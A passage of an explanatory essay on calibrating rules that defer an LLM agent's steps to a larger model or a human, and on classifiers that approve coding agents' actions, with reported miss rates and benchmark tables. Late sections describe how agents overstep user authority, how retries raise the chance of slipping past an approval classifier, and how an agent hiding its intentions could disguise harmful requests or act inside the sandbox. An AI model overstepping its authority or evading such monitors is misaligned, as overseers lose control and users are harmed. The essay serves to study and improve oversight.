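With m = 0.01 and n = 50, the chance of at least one miss is about 39%. Only harmful steps count toward n. An agent that attempts one harmful step per run has a 1% chance of getting it past the rule each time, but over 50 such runs the company faces the same 39% chance.

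To keep the probability of missing at least one harmful step below 5% over 50 chances, the rule may miss only about 0.1% of harmful steps. By the earlier calculation, certifying that rate with 95% confidence requires testing the rule on 2,995 harmful steps and having it catch all of them.

Real misses are rarely independent. In the example, the probability that a run contains at least one miss could be anywhere from 1%, if all misses fall in the same runs, to 50%, if no run contains two. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports that errors in successive steps, which share inputs and a model, are positively correlated. The true probability is therefore probably below the 39% that independence implies, but a run with one miss is more likely to contain others.

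Calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that standard conformal methods assume exchangeable cases, while each step of an agent depends on its history. A developer can instead treat a run as one case and count it as an error if any harmful step gets through. The earlier figure of 59 error-free cases for a 5% limit then applies to runs, if the runs are independent and the rule was active in all of them.

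### Deferring one step at a time

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), lets a fixed language model plan for a robot and ask a human when it is unsure. The model scores the possible next actions, and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat q \,\}$$

Here s(x, y) is high for actions to which the model assigns low probability, and the cutoff q̂ is set on calibration data so that C(x) contains a correct action with a chosen probability. If C(x) contains only one action, the robot carries it out, and if it contains several, the robot asks the human to choose.

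Scoring every possible action can be too expensive when there are many, as Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, note. Their own method scores only the action that the model proposes, and a larger model replaces the human. Each step runs as follows:

1. The small model reasons in writing about the situation.
2. Given this reasoning, it picks one of the available commands.
3. The system computes the command's uncertainty u, which is the average token log-probability from the earlier cascades with its sign reversed.
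4. If u is above a threshold τ, the large model reasons from scratch and its command replaces the small model's.
5. The environment carries out the command, and the small model starts the next step.

Piatrashyn and colleagues call u the perplexity, though it is strictly the logarithm of the perplexity.

To choose a score, they recorded 100 runs of Qwen3-80B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and had GPT-5.2 label all 2,411 steps as useful or not. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.684 on the commands and 0.616 on the written reasoning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.665 on the commands, so repeated sampling did not improve on perplexity. Token scores suit commands, as they do multiple-choice answers, because commands are short and come from a fixed list.

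The main tests used 400 ALFWorld tasks and 200 tasks from MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each run could last up to 50 steps. The table shows the share of successful runs.

| System | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| With GPT-5.2, random deferral | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| With GPT-5.2, deferral by perplexity | 80.8% | 95.0% |
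| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the pair matched GPT-5.2 with about 15% of the calls that GPT-5.2 made alone, for $16 instead of $45. On MiniGrid, the pair scored four points lower than GPT-5.2. Random deferral achieved much of the gain on both benchmarks. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that perplexity did better than random deferral for every pair of models, but the difference is small compared with the sampling error.

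On ALFWorld, most deferrals came late in a run, as the small model grew more uncertain after it had already made a mistake. Late deferral is tolerable when the agent can undo the mistake, but it is useless after an irreversible action, such as sending the wrong letter.

The calibration also shows that a deferral rule changes its own inputs. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold τ so that the rule would have called the large model an average of five times per run on recorded small-model runs. In the ALFWorld test, deferral by perplexity made only 2.9 to 3.7 calls per run. They attribute such differences to the large model's actions, which alter the small model's later uncertainty. Shorter runs probably explain part of the difference, because random deferral ignores uncertainty and also made fewer than five calls per run. Recalibrating τ with deferral switched on would correct for both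 effects.

### Calibrating stopping and deferral together

A small model on a phone or robot spends most of its computation on reasoning before it acts. Shortening that reasoning saves energy but affects the confidence score. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) therefore jointly calibrate how much the model reasons and when it defers.

The system adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations every 16 tokens and estimates whether the intended action has settled. The probe is trained on full reasoning traces, in which a position counts as settled if cutting the reasoning there, and at every later checked position, gives the same action as the full trace. When the probe's score passes a threshold λ_L, the model stops reasoning and outputs an action. If the perplexity of that action is above a second threshold λ_D, a larger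 model in the cloud chooses the action instead.

Longer reasoning can hide the errors that deferral should catch. On GSM8K problems that the small model got wrong, its perplexity fell on average as it kept reasoning. Perplexity was still high enough to trigger deferral when the probe would have stopped the model, but not by the end of the trace.

To set the thresholds, Farzaneh and Simeone use *Learn then Test* on complete runs. For each candidate pair λ = (λ_L, λ_D), they run the whole system on N calibration tasks and compute two p-values:

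$$p^R = \Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(N, R_{\min}) \ge \text{successes}\big], \qquad p^C = \exp\big(-2N\,[\,C_{\max} - \bar c\,]_+^2\big)$$

R_min is the required success rate, C_max the highest permitted average share of deferred steps, c̄ the observed share, and [z]₊ is z if positive and 0 otherwise. A pair passes if the larger p-value meets the Bonferroni limit. Among the passing pairs, the system takes the one with the least reasoning. The guarantee is

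$$\Pr\big[R(\hat\lambda) \ge R_{\min} \;\text{ and }\; C_D(\hat\lambda) \le C_{\max}\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where R and C_D are the true success rate and deferral share of the chosen pair λ̂. Dependence between steps does no harm, because each run supplies one success or failure and one deferral share. The calibration runs must be independent draws from the same distribution as future runs.

The guarantee covers averages over many runs and does not limit harmful actions within a single run. When no pair passes, the system falls back on the small model with full reasoning and no deferral, which respects the cloud budget but may miss the required success rate. A developer worried about errors would want a default that puts the success rate ahead of the budget.

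The small model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the cloud model was a 14- or 32-billion-parameter version. The budget C_max was a generous 0.70, and δ was 0.10. The table gives averages over 50 random splits for GSM8K and for MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

| Task | System | Solved | Deferred | Local reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Small model alone | 85.2% | 0% | 173 |
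| GSM8K | Calibrated deferral, full reasoning | 86.4% | 8.2% | 173 |
| GSM8K | Joint calibration | 89.0% | 25.5% | 18 |
| GSM8K | Large model alone | 90.6% | 100% | – |
| MBPP | Small model alone | 71.9% | 0% | 1,183 |
| MBPP | Calibrated deferral, full reasoning | 77.9% | 78.6% | 1,206 |
| MBPP | Joint calibration | 71.4% | 34.6% | 422 |
| MBPP | Large model alone | 81.0% | 100% | – |

On MBPP, the joint system solved no more problems than the small model alone, so its benefit there is less local computation. Stopping early without deferral solved only 62.0% of the problems.

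Both of the preceding tasks take a single step. In HotpotQA, the agent takes up to seven steps to search for the facts behind an answer. Joint calibration met a required success rate of 22% with 742 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,312 for calibrated deferral alone. In a simulated household with four rooms and at most six steps, it met a required rate of 52% with 64% fewer tokens. It also had the higher success rate in both HotpotQA and the household task, which fits the idea that long reasoning hides uncertainty.

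In a separate comparison on GSM8K, simply cutting all reasoning at 80 tokens was more accurate than the probe (93.3% against 91.3%) and deferred fewer problems (15.9% against 22.1%). A fixed limit also needs no access to the model's activations. However, the probe used only 17 tokens, so it is the better choice when local computation is scarce.

### Handing over the rest of the task

A rule can also give the larger model control for the rest of the run. Waiting to switch provides more evidence that the small model is failing, but leaves less chance of recovery. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem in which an agent repeatedly estimates its chance of success. Under a simplifying assumption about the signals the agent receives, the best policy compares this estimate with a threshold that changes over time.

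Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, learn such a rule for two unmodified agents. At step t, it computes

$$q(t) = \pi(x)\; F\big(R(t) \mid x\big)$$

R(t) is a running total of warning signs, such as repeated or invalid actions and stalled progress. F is the estimated probability that this total is high enough to warrant a handover, and π(x) is the estimated probability that the larger model can do the task. The larger model takes over permanently when the score q(t) reaches a threshold. Because q(t) cannot exceed π(x), the rule avoids handing over tasks that both models would fail.

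Training uses one complete run of each task by each model. Where only the larger model succeeded, another language model reads the smaller model's failed run and marks when handing over would have helped and recovery was still possible. The table shows success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 67 DABench data-analysis tasks. The larger model had 27 billion parameters. Average cost is in brackets, with one call to a 4-billion-parameter model counted as 1.

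| Rule | ALFWorld, 4B agent | ALFWorld, 9B agent | DABench, 9B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 1.5% (49) | 12.7% (102) | 59.7% (13) |
| Choose a model before starting | 45.5% (226) | 33.6% (213) | 67.2% (30) |
| Defer single steps | 23.1% (126) | 31.3% (168) | 67.2% (24) |
| Permanent handover | 48.5% (191) | 45.5% (165) | 73.1% (20) |
| Large model alone | 50.7% (231) | 50.7% (231) | 68.7% (39) |

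The middle column gives the fairest comparison because deferring single steps and handing over permanently cost almost the same there, yet their results differ by 14 points. After each deferred step, control returned to a model that could rarely finish a task. The small models used by Piatrashyn and colleagues had at least 70 billion parameters and solved over 60% of the ALFWorld tasks alone. Step-by-step deferral probably needs a small model that can use the help. The lead on DABench is only four tasks and could be chance.

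*AEGIS* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen robot controller to estimate risk, switches to a stronger frozen controller while the risk is high, and then switches back. The weaker controller keeps running in the background to supply the risk estimate, so it uses compute throughout. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) instead trains an outer controller that adjusts a frozen agent's prompts, tools and step budget, and includes a rule for handing low-confidence cases to a human.

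### Classifiers that approve an agent's actions

Coding agents already run under similar rules, which test whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. The rules above instead test whether someone else would act better.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them. In auto mode, a separate classifier handles most of the approvals. Reading files and editing within the project need no check. For other actions, the classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, then reasons more slowly about any action it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

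When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. The system calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This leeway is necessary because the classifier wrongly blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 200 checked harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

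Misses were more common, with the classifier letting through about 17% of the real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. Retries also give an agent more chances to get past the classifier. If it made three equally dangerous attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Most retries are presumably safer than the blocked action, so the real figure should be lower.

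The miss rate depends heavily on the test cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode let through about 80% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Some of these were file edits, which the classifier never checks, but the classifier also missed about 70% of the unauthorized actions it did check.

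OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, which checks only actions that would leave a sandbox (a restricted environment). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use at OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which the reviewer checks 720 and blocks seven, and three of those seven reach the user. The reviewer caught about 90% of artificial cases of overstepping. Trębacz and colleagues caution that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

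A classifier's high miss rate has to be compared with that of the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers rejected 14% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

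The testers were not working on their own code, and the study comes from the company that sells the product, so 14% may understate how careful developers are with their own systems. The decline within a session matters more for deferral in general. The formulas above treat the expert's accuracy p_e(x) as independent of the rule, but a person who receives too many cases becomes less accurate. A rule that defers less often may therefore get better decisions on the cases it defers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

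### The state the agent leaves behind

A human expert who takes over in the middle of a task inherits whatever the agent has done so far, whereas in single-question deferral the expert starts from the same question as the model. Let V_e(s) be the probability that the expert can complete the task from situation s. If a run needs a handover, the deferral rule can choose the moment t, but the run's chance of success can't exceed the highest V_e(s_t) along the frozen agent's path.

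Suppose one version of the company's agent changes supplier records as it goes, while another works on a copy and keeps a list of open questions. When the rule detects trouble, the human can complete 50% of the first agent's tasks and 90% of the second's. Changing the threshold would not make the first agent work like the second. A stricter threshold would make the first agent hand over before it has changed much, but also before there is evidence of a problem, so the human would receive many tasks the agent could have finished.

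In training, Fang and colleagues reward a call for help only when the larger model then succeeds. In a task with lasting side effects, the same reward would favour agents that postpone irreversible steps and leave their work usable. Lei and Huang keep both agents fixed, so their results don't show how much such training would help. Their estimate π(x) comes from runs that the larger model started itself, so it doesn't measure whether that model can succeed after another agent has spoiled the run.

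Without training, a developer can save copies of the system's state, restrict the agent to a sandbox, or require approval for every irreversible action. If the agent's actions can be reversed, the expert can also restart the task, though the company then pays for the abandoned work. These measures limit the damage, but a person who takes over at step 40 still has to work out what the agent did in the earlier steps.
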